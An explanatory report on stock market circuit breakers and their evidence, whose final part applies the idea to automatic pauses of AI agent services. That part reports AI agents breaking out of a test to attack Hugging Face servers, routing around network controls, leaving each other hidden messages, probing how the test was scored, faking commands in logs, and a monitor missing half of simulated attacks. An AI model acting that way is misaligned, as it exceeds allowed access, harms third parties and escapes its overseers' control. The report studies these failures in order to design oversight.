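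Under this proposal, trading would probably not have halted on 9 March. The index's stocks were already worth at least 7 percent less at the open than at the previous close, and the day's low was only about 1 percent below the opening level. But if the market opened 8 percent lower and kept falling, the first halt would not come until it was 11.7 percent below the previous close. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares would care about the whole loss, including the overnight part.

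Optiver's complaint about two auctions also applies to few of the index's stocks on 16 March. Most had not finished their opening auction when the halt began, so the halt postponed that auction rather than adding a second one. Using the opening price would also create new problems. Some NYSE stocks open late, as they did on 9 March, so the exchanges would have to choose when the index had an opening value. Nobody would know the thresholds before trading began. Optiver acknowledged that differences between exchanges' opening auctions would complicate its proposal.

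Optiver had better evidence on futures. While E-mini futures were stuck at their 5 percent limit, SPY kept trading and fell further, and the gap between their prices grew to more than 2 percent. Each time the limit ended at 9:30 a.m., futures dropped to match SPY. SPY normally accounts for about 4 percent of the money traded in SPY and E-mini futures together, but its share was about 20 percent while futures were at the limit. Investors who could not switch to SPY had no good way to reduce their risk.

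CME's wider limit and earlier reopening of futures during a halt dealt with part of the problem. With a 7 percent limit, futures would still have been stuck on 16 March, when the index fell 7 percent almost immediately. Optiver had wanted CME to halt futures for ten minutes at the limit, hold a five-minute auction and then let them trade lower. It also wanted to extend the coordinated market-wide halts to the hours before the stock market opens. Coordinated rules outside regular hours will matter more as stock exchanges begin overnight trading.

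The working group also considered raising Level 1 from 7 percent to 10. An SEC advisory subcommittee had recommended this in 2016, citing evidence from China that selling sped up as the market approached a 7 percent limit. If prices had followed the same path in March 2020, a 10 percent threshold would have caused only one halt, on 16 March, because the largest falls on the other three days were between 8 and 10 percent.

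The group saw no reason for the change. Since 1962 the index had fallen 7 percent or more below the previous close on only 16 days, so a 7 percent threshold would rarely stop trading. On 11 March it fell 6.07 percent and then rose without reaching Level 1. On each of the four halt days it fell further after the halt but never reached Level 2. The group concluded that neither threshold had pulled prices towards it.

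The index's behaviour around Level 2 is some evidence against a magnet effect there, especially on 16 March, when it came within a percentage point of that level. The evidence on Level 1 is weak, because the index's moves after a halt don't show whether people had sold earlier because they expected one, and 11 March is only one day of data.

The group left the length of the halt at 15 minutes because CME had only just changed when futures reopen. Connault pointed out that computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the time is mainly for people. During the halt on 9 March, he saw moments when traders suddenly cancelled many orders at once for no visible market reason, possibly because a person had intervened. He thought traders were in the best position to say whether the time was useful.

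### From pilot to permanent rules

The working group recommended making the 2012 rules permanent without changes, and the NYSE filed a proposal to do so on 2 July 2021. On 30 September the SEC began formal proceedings because the proposal included no continuing review and did not require the NYSE itself to take part in tests. SEC staff met with exchanges and firms four days later (Cohen, 2021, *Meeting with Exchange and Industry Representatives Concerning Market Wide Circuit Breaker Proposal*).

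The NYSE amended its proposal on 28 February 2022. The SEC, which had received no public comments, approved it on 16 March, two days before the pilot was due to expire. Each exchange has its own copy of the market-wide rule, so other exchanges had to file too, as NYSE Chicago did in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change*.

The SEC did not accept all of the working group's conclusions. The group believed the halts had calmed the market, because quotes moved less from second to second afterwards. The SEC replied that prices usually move most just after the open and then settle, so the calm after the three morning halts might have come anyway. There was also almost no trading before those halts to compare with. Volatility appeared to rise after halts in some securities, although the SEC could not tell whether the halts caused this.

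The SEC nevertheless found that the halts had worked mechanically and did not appear to have harmed the market. This was a modest basis for a permanent rule, but the SEC recognized that the effect of halts is hard to measure because they are rare and happen only when prices are already volatile. If it had required proof from a pilot that halts calm the market, the rules might have stayed temporary for decades.

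The SEC responded to this uncertainty by requiring continuing reviews. The exchanges must study any halt and any fall of more than 5 percent, and they must review the rules whenever one of them changes how it reopens stocks after a market-wide halt. The reopening problems of August 2015 are a good reason for that last requirement.

The permanent rules also require yearly tests. Firms that the exchanges designate must take part in at least one test a year. They must confirm that they can receive, or have tried to receive, the messages that stop and restart trading, and that they can send orders in their usual way after a Level 1 or Level 2 halt. A firm that cannot process one of the messages must tell the exchange which one and, if it knows, why. The NYSE must take part in every industry-wide test and keep the records. These tests can find a broken connection, but they cannot show how many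 people will send orders to an auction in a real crash.

### Near approaches since 2020

The S&P 500 does not appear to have triggered a market-wide halt since 18 March 2020. It came close on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping import tariffs, when it closed 6.0 percent lower. It had fallen 4.8 percent the day before, but the two-day loss of about 10.5 percent did not trigger a halt because the thresholds reset each day. The fall on 4 April was still large enough to require a review under the 2022 rules.

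A sell-off in AI companies' shares in November 2026 was slower than the March 2020 declines. On Friday 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent to 6,910.39, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). That was about 237 points above the day's Level 1 threshold of 6,673.52. The index lost 8.6 percent over the week. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* that it was more than 10 percent below its 6 October record.

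On 20 November, the Dow, which the market-wide rules used before 2012, fell only 1.9 percent, while the Nasdaq composite fell 5.3 percent. If the rules had followed the Nasdaq composite, the exchanges would have had to review them. With the S&P 500 or the Dow, even a severe fall in one industry can leave the market far from a halt, and only the price bands on individual stocks may restrict trading.

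## Whether halts calm a market or hasten the fall

The SEC found that the four halts of March 2020 had worked mechanically, but it could not tell whether they had calmed the market. Since the 1987 crash, economists have disagreed about whether halts calm markets. Some think a halt brings buyers back, while others think traders sell sooner when they expect a halt, which helps cause the fall.

### How a halt might help

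When prices fall fast, traders may not know why, and brokers may not know which customers can still pay. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, trace the case for halts to the Brady task force. A halt gives firms time to take in the news and reconsider their positions. It also lets brokers collect margin, the money customers must deposit to cover losses on positions bought with borrowed money.

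In 1991, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued that a halt slows trading but gives traders better information. Under continuous trading, people can deal at once but know little about what everyone else would pay.

Uncertainty about the price an order will get matters most to buyers. Suppose an investor thinks a stock is worth $50 and sees it trading at $44. If the price is jumping around, an order sent at $44 may go through at $49, which leaves little reason to send it. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, notes that this uncertainty can keep well-informed traders away. After a halt, everyone who trades in the auction gets the same price.

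A halt helps only if the stock has fallen too far. Guillaumie and colleagues call a price move fundamental when traders have learned something new about a company's value, and transitory when they are selling for other reasons, such as a need for cash. A halt can bring in buyers to correct a transitory fall, but after bad news it mostly delays the new price. Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that halts only postpone volatility until trading resumes. A trigger based only on price halts trading in both cases.

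### How a halt might do harm

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described the magnet effect in a 1994 model of investors who must trade regardless of price. Suppose a fund must sell $30 million of shares by the close to pay departing investors and plans to sell steadily all afternoon. At noon the market is down 6 percent. A halt could leave the fund unable to sell, so it sells everything immediately. There are fewer buyers at noon than over a whole afternoon, so the price falls further. That brings the halt closer and gives other funds a reason to sell early too.

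When prices fall, investors with no deadline to sell may sell too. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare such a fall to a bank run. Draus and Van Achter concluded from an earlier model, summarized by Guillaumie and colleagues, that a halt is most useful when few traders are likely to need cash urgently, because it can then stop a run without trapping many people who have good reasons to sell.

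### A model in which nobody panics

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that a halt can speed up a fall even when no investor panics or faces a deadline. In its model, two groups of investors trade one stock and can lend to each other. The stock pays out at the end of the day, and the groups disagree about how much it will pay. If the price falls 5 percent from its starting price, the market closes for the rest of the day.

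Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth:

price = 1 ÷ (optimists' share of wealth ÷ optimists' valuation + pessimists' share of wealth ÷ pessimists' valuation)

If the optimists value the stock at $100 and own 90 percent of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at $98, the price is $99.80. A circuit breaker changes this in four steps:

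1. The optimists borrow to buy more stock, and the pessimists sell short. With the figures that Chen and colleagues chose, the optimists start with about three dollars of stock for every dollar of wealth.
2. While the market is open, the optimists can limit their losses by selling as the price falls. Once it closes they cannot, and further bad news could ruin them. They therefore have to repay all their debts by the moment of the halt.
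3. If nobody borrows, nobody can lend, so the pessimists also end up with all their wealth in the stock. They accept this only if the price drops to their own valuation. In the example, a halt at the start of the day would take the price to $98, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth.
4. Everyone can foresee this drop, so the price starts moving towards the pessimists' valuation before the halt. Bad news now lowers the price in two ways, because the stock is worth less and the halt is nearer.

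In the fourth step, the stock becomes more volatile as it approaches the threshold. Chen and colleagues assumed that news about the payout has a volatility of 3 percent a day. Without a circuit breaker, the stock's own volatility peaks at about 3.2 percent. With one, it reaches 6 percent at the threshold a quarter of the way through the day. The circuit breaker also makes the stock more likely to fall to the threshold. A regulator who chose a threshold using prices from before the rule would therefore underestimate how often trading would halt.

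Surprisingly, a halt lowers the price more when the pessimists own less of the wealth. If each group owned half, the price in the example would be $98.99 without a halt, so a halt would lower it by only about a dollar.

The model's circuit breaker also has the benefit of making extremely wide price swings within a day less likely. Its harmful effects depend on the model's assumptions. If the optimists are rich enough to own the whole market without borrowing, a circuit breaker can raise the price and reduce volatility. The model's halt lasts until the end of the day, and its effects are stronger in the morning, when investors would be stuck for longer. A 15-minute halt should therefore matter much less to them.

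A later version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), tested the predictions on E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest circuit breaker threshold. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the threshold came closer, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold.

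These results fit the model, but markets are volatile in a crash with or without circuit breakers. There is also little data near the threshold. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 had fallen at least 6 percent on only five days since LULD began, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

A different kind of trigger might weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, found smaller side effects when a halt depended on volatility instead of the price level. Hui Chen, who helped develop the earlier model, also advises regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

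### China in January 2016

After Chinese stocks fell steeply in 2015, the country introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 5 percent below its previous close. If the index fell 7 percent, the market would close for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent, which triggered a halt. Its loss reached 7 percent seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the market closed 30 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rules that evening, and the index rose 2 percent the next day.

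One possible cause is that a 5 percent threshold was too close to ordinary price moves. If a market's volatility is 3 percent a day, as in the model, and prices move at random, the market will be down 5 percent at some point on about one day in eleven. If volatility is 1 percent, this will almost never happen. Chen told Vereckey that China should have set wider thresholds than the United States because its market is more volatile. A threshold that was too narrow would explain why trading stopped twice within four days, but not why the index reached the second threshold so soon after reopening.

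The gap between the thresholds explains that better. The next table compares the Chinese rules with the two sets of US rules that have halted trading.

| | First threshold reached | Second threshold | Effect of the second threshold | Days with a first halt | Days that reached the second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | 4.5 percent | 7.2 percent | Closed the market, because it came half an hour before the end of the day | 1 | 1 |
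| China, 2016 | 5 percent | 7 percent | Closes the market for the day | 2 | 2 |
| United States, 2020 | 7 percent | 13 percent | 15-minute halt | 4 | 0 |

On three of the four halt days in March 2020, the S&P 500 eventually lost more than 9 percent. A US rule that closed the market two percentage points below the first halt, as the Chinese rules did, could have ended trading early on those three days even without a magnet effect.

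When the next threshold is near and would end the day's trading, investors also have a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumes. The speed of the Chinese fall on 4 January suggests that many did. The index lost about 0.3 percent a minute between the two halts, compared with about 0.1 percent a minute for the Dow between its two halts in 1997.

Another possible cause was that the regulator had published the thresholds in advance, which Guillaumie and colleagues think may have encouraged investors to sell early in an already nervous market. Some European exchanges make this harder. Only about half of those in their study disclose their thresholds, and the auction that restarts trading usually ends at a random moment. But the US thresholds were just as public in March 2020, and when thresholds are secret, potential buyers can't prepare for a halt. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear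 evidence on which approach is better.

The March 2020 halts also make it unlikely that halts alone caused the Chinese closures. The most plausible cause is that the first threshold was low and the second, which ended trading for the day, was close to it. But this explanation rests on a handful of days in two very different markets, and bad news might have pushed the CSI 300 down 7 percent anyway.

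### Tests of the market-wide halts

The working group's view was that the March 2020 halts calmed the market. It based this on how far quotes moved from one second to the next, comparing the four halt days with January 2020 and with the rest of the turbulent period from 24 February to 1 May.

Soon after trading resumed, quotes moved much less, but the group's report is inconsistent about how calm they became. According to its analysis, volatility on the halt days settled near the level of the rest of the turbulent period, with ETPs closer to January levels. According to its conclusions, volatility returned to January levels, which is a much stronger claim than the analysis supports.

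The group had more useful evidence from 18 March, the only day on which the market had been trading for hours before the halt. From 12:50 to 12:55 p.m., just before the halt, the number of shares traders were offering to buy or sell at the best prices was close to January levels for most types of security. For ordinary stocks, it was slightly larger than in the rest of the turbulent period. If traders had feared being locked in, buyers might have withdrawn as the index's fall approached 7 percent.

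*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, describes a study by the federation's own researchers of the same four halts. They examined trades and quotes in companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. On average, selling pressure eased after the halts and prices stopped falling. The effects were about the same for both groups, so index membership seems to have made no difference. Firms that usually quote bids and offers were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock.

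The researchers also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which counts against a magnet effect. Chen and colleagues, however, found heavier trading near the threshold. The two results may be compatible, because somebody in a hurry to reduce risk is more likely to sell E-mini futures than shares in a medium-sized company. The federation represents exchanges, which run the circuit breakers, so an independent study would be more persuasive.

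Li and Yao (2023) found in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* that the halts helped to stabilize the market, although trading conditions got worse at first. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

Liquidity was still poor the day after the halt of 27 October 1997. Goldstein and Kavajecz, cited by Guillaumie and colleagues, found that investors were unwilling to resubmit orders that had expired when the market closed early. With fewer orders waiting on the NYSE, it took less buying or selling to move a price.

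A more recent paper, *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026), studies brief halts in E-mini futures set off by economic data releases. A halt spreads the price change over time, so the usual statistical methods, which treat it as a single jump, give the wrong answer. The paper instead compares the whole change in the futures price with the change implied by other market prices. The futures price mostly overshot, meaning that it moved further than the news justified. These halts are much shorter than a Level 1 halt and often follow scheduled announcements, so the result may not carry over to a crash. In theory, though, halts are least useful when news is moving the price, as it was here.

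### Tests of pauses in single stocks

Single stocks pause thousands of times a year, so researchers have far more data on these pauses than on market-wide halts. A fair comparison is still hard to find, because a pause happens when a stock is at its most volatile, and the volatility would often have subsided without a pause.

Guillaumie and colleagues collected data on 10,000 instruments, mostly stocks, traded in the EU between April and December 2016. They counted the same stock on two exchanges as two instruments. Trading halted 8,896 times, across 3,360 of the instruments. After the halts, volatility was significantly lower, but the gap between bids and offers was wider. The halts did not seem to stop prices from adjusting to new information.

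That study mostly compares the periods before and after a halt, so it can't show how much of the calm the halt produced. Its most distinctive finding is that when a stock paused on its main exchange, trading on other venues almost stopped too, even though EU exchanges do not have to halt together. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker, and found that it happened because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price.

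Hautsch and Horvath tried to find out what would have happened without a pause. They compared 1,513 Nasdaq trading pauses from June 2010 to June 2014, 400 under the single-stock pilot and 1,113 under LULD, with similar price moves in the same stocks before June 2010, when no pause rule existed.

The pauses helped to end price trends. Traders placed more orders against a price move even before a pause began, but they did so only after the rule took effect. Hautsch and Horvath think the rule protected these traders from losses if the price kept moving the same way. Quotes also settled near a new price early in the pause, which suggests that having a pause mattered more than how long it lasted.

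However, volatility and trading volume were higher than in the comparison episodes, both before the pause and for up to 30 minutes after it, and the gap between bids and offers widened. The published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019), concludes that pauses "do not 'cool off' markets but cause extra volatility".

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found the opposite in Tokyo. They object that trading changed between the periods Hautsch and Horvath compared. For example, fast automated traders may have become more important, and matching price moves of similar size does not remove such differences.

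One study uses the fact that the Tokyo Stock Exchange sets its limits in yen instead of percentages. If the limit is 30 yen for all stocks priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a stock at 1,000 yen pauses after a 3 percent move, while one at 1,490 yen pauses after about 2 percent. This difference has little to do with the companies, so if the stocks that are more likely to pause are calmer afterwards, the pauses are probably the reason.

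Kasahara and Yamada studied the 500 most valuable listed companies from January 2014 to March 2021, about 873,000 daily observations. Stocks paused at the morning open in roughly 9 percent of them. The pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between bids and offers, because traders used the time to place orders against the price move. On 13 March 2020, for example, orders for Toyota's shares would have matched at 5,850 yen at 9:00 a.m., but buyers responded during the pause and the stock opened nine minutes later at 5,926 yen.

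Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the pauses. Most of the Tokyo pauses delayed the start of trading and could end as soon as orders came back into balance. The median pause lasted three minutes. LULD pauses interrupt trading already in progress, last at least five minutes, and mostly affect smaller companies. Kasahara and Yamada expect the same benefits wherever traders can place orders during a pause, as they can in the United States. But since all the stocks they compared were subject to the pause rule, their method measures the effects of a pause better than it measures how the rule changes trading beforehand.

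The benefits in Tokyo were largest for stocks that traded less often. They were weaker for volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, presumably because the buyers a pause would normally attract had losses elsewhere or were waiting for other prices to settle. Market-wide halts happen only when the whole market is falling, so good results for single-stock pauses are weak evidence that market-wide halts work.

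Halts may also benefit other stocks. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that halts may not improve trading in the halted stock but help stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks when the market is falling.

Direct tests for a magnet effect have also had mixed results. Guillaumie and colleagues summarize studies of exchanges with price limits. In Taiwan, prices sped up towards the upper limit, with only weak evidence of the same at the lower one. In India, trading sped up near the lower limit but not the upper one. A Korean study also found a magnet effect.

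The best US evidence suggests that halts calm a market rather than hasten its fall. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) compared stocks with and without a circuit breaker at the same time, which was possible because the single-stock pilot covered some stocks months before others. They found that extreme price moves became rarer and smaller, and they saw no magnet effect. Well-informed traders traded less near the trigger because a pause would have stopped them from profiting from what they knew. The drawback, according to Hautsch and Horvath's summary of an earlier draft, was that prices responded too little to news.

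### The missing comparisons

Market-wide halts have occurred on only four days since 2013, and near misses such as 11 March 2020 are rare too, so researchers can learn little by comparing days on which the S&P 500 just reached a 7 percent fall with days on which it just missed. Central banks and governments were also announcing rescue measures in March 2020, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of 15 minutes without trading.

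*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates the same market with and without a halt, using computer-generated traders and a burst of mistaken orders that lasts for a fixed time. A halt uses up part of that time, so fewer mistaken orders reach the market and the price falls less. This is a good argument for halts when the cause is a short malfunction, but it does not apply when investors still want to sell after trading resumes.

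Levels 2 and 3 have never stopped trading, so nobody knows how investors would behave close to them. The working group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect at 20 percent because it lacked data. Of the three levels, Level 3 most resembles the halt in Chen and colleagues' model because it closes the market for the rest of the day. Even on 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 was almost eight percentage points away from Level 3. The only evidence of how markets behave near a threshold that would end the day's trading comes from 27 October 1997 and the two days in China, and the market reached the threshold each time.

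## What could trigger an automatic pause of an AI service

Stock market halts are based on public prices. An AI service has no equivalent, so a provider that wants an automatic pause first has to decide what to measure. The problem is most pressing for agents, AI models that take actions such as running code or searching websites with little supervision.

Each market rule has four parts, and a rule for pausing an AI service needs the same four. For a Level 1 halt, the signal is the S&P 500, the reference value is its previous close, the threshold is a 7 percent fall, and the scope is every US stock.

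### Existing proposals

The proposal closest to the market rules comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled marketplace in which AI agents trade services. Circuit breakers would slow or halt the agents when monitored risk passed a threshold. Possible signals include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a high rate of new tools appearing. The response could start with higher transaction costs or a cap on requests for the fastest agents, and go as far as pausing all non-essential agent activity.

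The paper covers the signal and the scope, but it gives no reference values or thresholds and does not define "non-essential". The LULD Plan, by comparison, sets every percentage and time limit. Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep details of the monitoring from the agents so the agents cannot plan around it. US exchanges publish their thresholds, which lets buyers prepare for a halt. An AI provider doesn't need buyers to return after a pause, so secrecy would do less harm, although customers would still want to know when their service might stop.

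*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, explains that the rules have to exist in advance because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise in real time.

"Circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated training method that Zou and colleagues described in 2024. It changes a model's internal processing so that the model stops if it begins to produce harmful output. The method works inside a single model and doesn't measure activity across a service.

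Most proposals from 2026 are for switches that people operate. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one for AI agents, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Tsipursky (2026), in *Why AI Needs Brakes Before It Can Go Faster*, notes that the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action. Neither the product nor the bill, as described, includes a measured signal that would stop a system automatically.

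The Bank of England is considering the opposite arrangement, in which trading in financial assets would halt if AI models misbehaved, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

OpenAI has moved closer to an automatic rule since July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning and pages staff about the most severe problems. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building software to end a test if nobody answers. It is still developing a list of triggers by severity and has not published any numbers.

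### What a provider could measure

A provider has several candidate signals, and each can mislead.

| Signal | What it counts | How it can mislead | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked out-of-scope actions | Attempts to use systems or credentials that the task does not allow | The count stays low if agents find a route without a block | An auditor with access to the logs |
| Security-filter hits | Requests or answers that a filter marks as dangerous | People defending against attacks set it off too | An auditor with a sample of the flagged requests |
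| Traffic to outside systems | Connections that leave the provider's network | Agents can send traffic through a permitted service | The owners of the outside systems |
| Flags from an AI monitor | Signs of deception or sabotage in agents' reasoning and actions | The monitor misses some attacks | An auditor who reruns the monitor on stored records |
| Use of shared services | Files and messages on systems that many agents use | Ordinary heavy use looks similar | The service's operator, if it is a separate company |

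Security filters caused a false trigger during the July attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, which required submitting large amounts of the attacker's code. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model on its own computers. If the providers had also paused any account with many filter hits, they could have locked out the victim during its investigation.

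AI monitors have the opposite weakness of missing attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed the same half of the attacks every time, and it caught only eight in all ten tests.

A provider also controls what its signals mean. The count rises when the provider tightens a filter and falls when it loosens one, even if the agents haven't changed. Providers lose money during a pause, so they have a reason to define signals narrowly. Exchanges earn money from trading too, but they can't redefine the price of a stock to avoid a halt.

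Independent checks would help. A House bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit those models to auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases or review the company's investigation, The Decoder reports.

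To investigate the July attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Nobody could do such a full check within minutes, so an outside body would need simpler signals, such as a count of connections to unapproved addresses.

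Agents may also tamper with the records. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained faked commands, all of them small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. A provider should still take its signals from equipment that the agents cannot alter, such as a separate firewall.

### An invented example of a threshold

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a platform that runs agents for customers normally blocks two out-of-scope actions in every five-minute window, and wants to pause when the count is unusually high. If the events are independent and their average rate is steady, the chance of exactly k blocked actions in a window is

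e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

The chance of seven or more is 0.45 percent. A day has 288 such windows, so a threshold of seven would cause about 1.3 false triggers a day. A threshold of ten would cause one about every 75 days.

A higher threshold also delays detection of a real problem. The last two columns show the average time before a pause if an attack raises the rate of blocked actions from its normal level to four or eight per window.

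| Threshold | False triggers | Time to detect a rate of 4 | Time to detect a rate of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 a day | 45 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 8 | 1 in 3 days | 1.6 hours | 9 minutes |
| 9 | 1 in 15 days | 3.9 hours | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 1 in 75 days | 10 hours | 18 minutes |

Raising the threshold from seven to ten removes nearly all the false triggers. It delays the pause by about ten minutes in an attack that quadruples the rate, and by more than nine hours in one that only doubles it. The best threshold therefore depends on how much damage agents can do during the delay.

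Wrongful pauses also become more frequent as the number of thresholds grows. If 10,000 accounts each had a normal rate of two and a threshold of ten, the platform would wrongly pause about 134 accounts a day. It would need a threshold of 13 to reduce this to about four a week.

### Agents do not act independently

Agents that are copies of one model tend to react to the same obstacle in the same way. Suppose the platform's blocked actions come in bursts of five, because an agent usually retries four times after a refusal. The average is still two blocked actions per window, but two bursts in one window now reach the threshold of ten. That would happen about 18 times a day instead of once in 75 days, and the platform would have to raise the threshold to 25 to get back to about one false trigger every two months.

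Counting each agent only once would remove the effect of retries, but many agents can still run into the same broken tool or impossible task. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent). OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Communication makes agents even less independent. OpenAI meant the agents in this test to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. METR found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on the main message board in its first three hours. After one agent showed on 11 July that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

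A sudden rush like this makes some signals easier to detect, because a count can go far past even a high threshold within hours. But a count of blocked actions can miss an attack during such a rush. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet, but the agent then got there through the package server. Any agent that learned the route from another could use it without being blocked.

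### A reference that moves with the problem

The platform in the example could use a rolling reference, as the price bands do, and pause when the count in a window reaches five times the average for the previous 24 hours. At first this threshold is also ten. Suppose blocked actions then increase by 10 percent a day. After 30 days the platform is blocking about 35 per window, more than 17 times the original rate, but the threshold has risen to about 166. A fixed threshold of ten would probably have triggered a pause within the first week.

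The fixed threshold would become too sensitive as the platform grows, as the exchanges' point-based triggers did when the Dow rose in the 1990s. If the platform doubles its customers, ordinary blocked actions double to four per window, and a threshold of ten would cause more than two false triggers a day. Counting blocked actions per thousand active agents would adjust for growth, as percentages did for the Dow. The platform could then combine a rolling threshold to catch sudden jumps with a fixed one to catch slow rises.

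OpenAI found a slow rise when it looked back at a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack. Agents increasingly probed systems outside their task as the run went on. The agents' overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. A trigger based on the total number of messages would have missed the rise in serious cases even with a fixed reference, so serious events need a separate count.

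Some signals need no statistics. If agents have no permission to reach the internet, the normal number of successful connections is zero, so one is enough to trigger a pause. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, which can work the same way. For example, no legitimate task would use a decoy password, so any attempt to use one is suspicious.

### Pauses of different scope

A provider could pause one account, the whole model, or one capability that agents have in every account, such as browsing the internet.

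| Pause | What stops | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One customer's agents, or a single agent's run | The account's own blocked actions reach the threshold |
| Capability | One function, for all accounts | Several unrelated accounts pause within an hour while using the same function, or one agent gets past a barrier |
| Model | All use of the model | The activity continues after a capability pause, or appears in several functions at once |

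The trigger for a capability pause resembles the one the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association proposed for halting the whole market once enough large stocks had paused. A provider can accept more false triggers for an account pause because each affects only one customer. Pausing a model by mistake would cut off everyone, including hospitals or companies that depend on the service, so a model pause should require stronger evidence.

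### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The table shows the main signals and OpenAI's response. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's report, and METR did not review how OpenAI handled its alerts. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. All times are UTC.

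| Date | What someone could have measured | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server, and around this time an internal team sees disallowed access | Agents can still use the server this way in June |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network, which sets off an alert | Staff trace the scan to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
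| 5 July | Agents' heavy traffic has brought down the package server | OpenAI takes the server offline, rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives agents internal data | None until 19 July |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | None until 19 July |
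| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action, after Hugging Face cuts the agents' access | None until 19 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual requests involving internal accounts set off an alert | Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |

OpenAI stopped the tests about five and a half hours after the last alert, but by then the attack had been over for just over six days. It linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The alert came from agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which were not part of the Hugging Face attack. Without those actions, OpenAI might have taken even longer.

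Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Detection worked on 27 June, when staff knew which test was responsible and that agents were using the package server as a message board, but they let the run continue. A rule that paused any run caught scanning the network would have prevented that, but a better monitor would not have. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, when a rule that doesn't wait for senior staff is most useful.

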